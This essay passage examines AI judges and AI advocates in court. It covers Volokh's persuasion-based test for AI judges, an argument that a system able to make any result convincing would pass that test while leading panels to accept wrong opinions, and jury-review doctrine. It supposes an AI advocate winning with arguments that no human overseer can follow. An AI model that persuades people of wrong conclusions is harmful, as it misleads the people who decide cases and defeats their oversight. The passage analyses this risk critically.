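Research on AI and fairness has mostly concerned AI as the judge. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. These findings don't show how people would view a human jury out-argued by an AI advocate. Because the tribunal would look the same as always, people might not object unless somebody told them what had happened.

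Public hostility to AI in court may also fade. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) cites polls in which Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26 percent in 1969 to 60 percent in 1978, while disapproval fell from 62 to 28 percent. But anyone could see that the first baby born that way, in 1978, was healthy, whereas nobody can tell that a verdict is correct by looking at it. People could therefore get used to AI in court whether or not it improved the results.

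### Persuasion as the test of a good judge

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argues that a decision can be legitimate without any human having reasoned its way to it. Software that could write briefs as persuasive as a good lawyer's could also write an opinion for each possible outcome of a case, estimate which one would persuade readers most, and choose that outcome. Volokh would test this AI judge against perhaps ten human judges on the same cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, would say which opinions persuaded them without knowing who wrote each one. The AI would pass if it did as well as the average human judge. He calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill.

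Volokh judges AI judges by persuasion instead of correctness because observers disagree about which legal answers are correct, and a single observer often finds several defensible. But an evaluator can report whether an opinion convinced her that its result was right. Volokh asks how she could sensibly call an AI a bad judge if it keeps convincing her. He requires the opinion to justify the result, not to describe how the software reached it, and he suspects that human judges often can't say why they decided as they did either. He answers the fear of manipulation by noting that the panel's members would have spent decades resisting trained persuaders.

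Volokh's panel of evaluators offers less protection than he suggests, since serving federal judges awarded lower damages after seeing a low figure in a meritless motion. He admits that the evaluators would have biases, but says that the judgment of trusted evaluators is the best test available.

A larger problem appears once a system can make either side of a case convincing. Suppose its chosen opinions persuade the panel in 90 percent of cases. The researchers then have it write opinions for the opposite results and show them to a fresh panel, which is persuaded in 85 percent. If every case has one right answer, then in 100 cases the panels accepted 175 opinions, of which at most 100 can be right. They must have accepted at least 75 wrong ones. In general, if the two acceptance rates are *a* and *b*,

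share of wrong opinions that the panel accepts ≥ *a* + *b* − 1.

A system that could persuade anyone of anything would have *a* and *b* both equal to 1, and the panel would accept every wrong opinion it saw. The system would pass Volokh's test perfectly even if it picked its results by tossing a coin. If some cases have no single right answer, as Volokh believes, accepting the system's opinion in those cases isn't a mistake, but the law isn't choosing the winner.

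This doesn't defeat Volokh's argument as it applies to systems about as persuasive as ordinary judges, the kind he had in mind. In Khan's debates, the advantage of defending the correct answer grew as the arguers became more persuasive, so *a* and *b* might move apart as systems improve, at least where the judges are AI models that can check quotations. The second panel would show which way the rates move in law, and it would be easy to add.

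Volokh's essay also contains a safer version of his proposal, in which an early kind of AI staff attorney would write an opinion for each outcome and the human judge would read them all and adopt one. A later kind would choose the winning opinion itself and show the judge only that one. Volokh treats the later kind as progress, but in most of the debate experiments people did better after hearing both sides than after hearing one. The software's choice could also be influenced, since a better advocate can sway AI judges.

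For questions of fact, Volokh would test accuracy rather than persuasiveness. He would give human and AI fact-finders recorded testimony and documents from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because decisive evidence turned up later, and count how many each got right. Ruth and Halden disagree mostly about facts, so this test fits their case. Researchers could also use it on human juries, with and without AI advocates. Volokh concedes that cases with known answers may not represent the ones that stay uncertain.

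Richard Re, whose conversation with Volokh helped to prompt that essay, expects persuasion to lose its value as it becomes common. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024), he predicts that AI will make judicial opinions easier to produce, livelier and less deliberative, and that courts will enter "a sort of arms race with the public". Judges would use AI to write more convincingly, while readers would grow cynical about legal reasoning in general as they learned how easily anyone can produce such writing.

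Cynicism about judicial opinions would be partly justified. If a convincing opinion can be written for either result, its persuasiveness is no evidence that the result is right. Readers might then go by who appointed the judge, as many already do with the Supreme Court. But opinions are useful even to people they don't persuade. They state rules that lower courts have to apply, and they give the losing side something definite to attack on appeal. Readers who distrust the rhetoric can still find specific errors, such as a mistake in arithmetic.

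### Verdicts without reasons

Re's worry doesn't apply to juries, which publish no opinions. Complaints that jurors don't understand their cases are much older than AI. American Heritage quotes the critic Storey, who wrote that "a jury must often agree upon a verdict without really considering the vital questions", and traces the concern to John Adams in the 1770s.

American courts have mostly declined to investigate whether jurors followed the argument. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), jurors reported after a fraud trial that some of them had drunk alcohol at lunch, used marijuana and cocaine, and slept through afternoon sessions. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right not to hear their testimony. It doubted that the jury system could survive efforts to perfect it by questioning jurors after every verdict. If sleeping jurors can return a binding verdict, the law can't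 require proof that jurors understood the case.

In criminal cases, appeal courts instead ask, under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), whether any rational fact-finder could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt on the evidence. In civil cases, they similarly ask whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. The verdict can stand even if the real jurors reasoned badly or not at all, as long as there was a sensible route from the evidence to the result. In Ruth's case, the more than doubled risk provides such a route, and appeal judges can follow it even if her jurors didn't.

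So Brewer asks more of jurors than the law does, but the law's weaker requirement could fail too. If Halden won with an argument that only a handful of statisticians could follow, the appeal judges couldn't trace its reasoning either. They would probably uphold the verdict anyway, because a qualified expert had testified to the conclusion and appeal judges usually defer to juries. Then no human with authority over the case would have understood why Halden won.

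A court could prevent this by treating an argument as unproved unless its advocate can put it in a form that a reasonable juror could follow. AI systems may be good at this, and an advocate with a sound case would have good reason to try. But some correct arguments can't be made that simple. If Ruth's rebuttal to the criticism about smoking were one of them, the rule would keep it from the jury along with Halden's sophistry, and she could lose a case she deserved to win.
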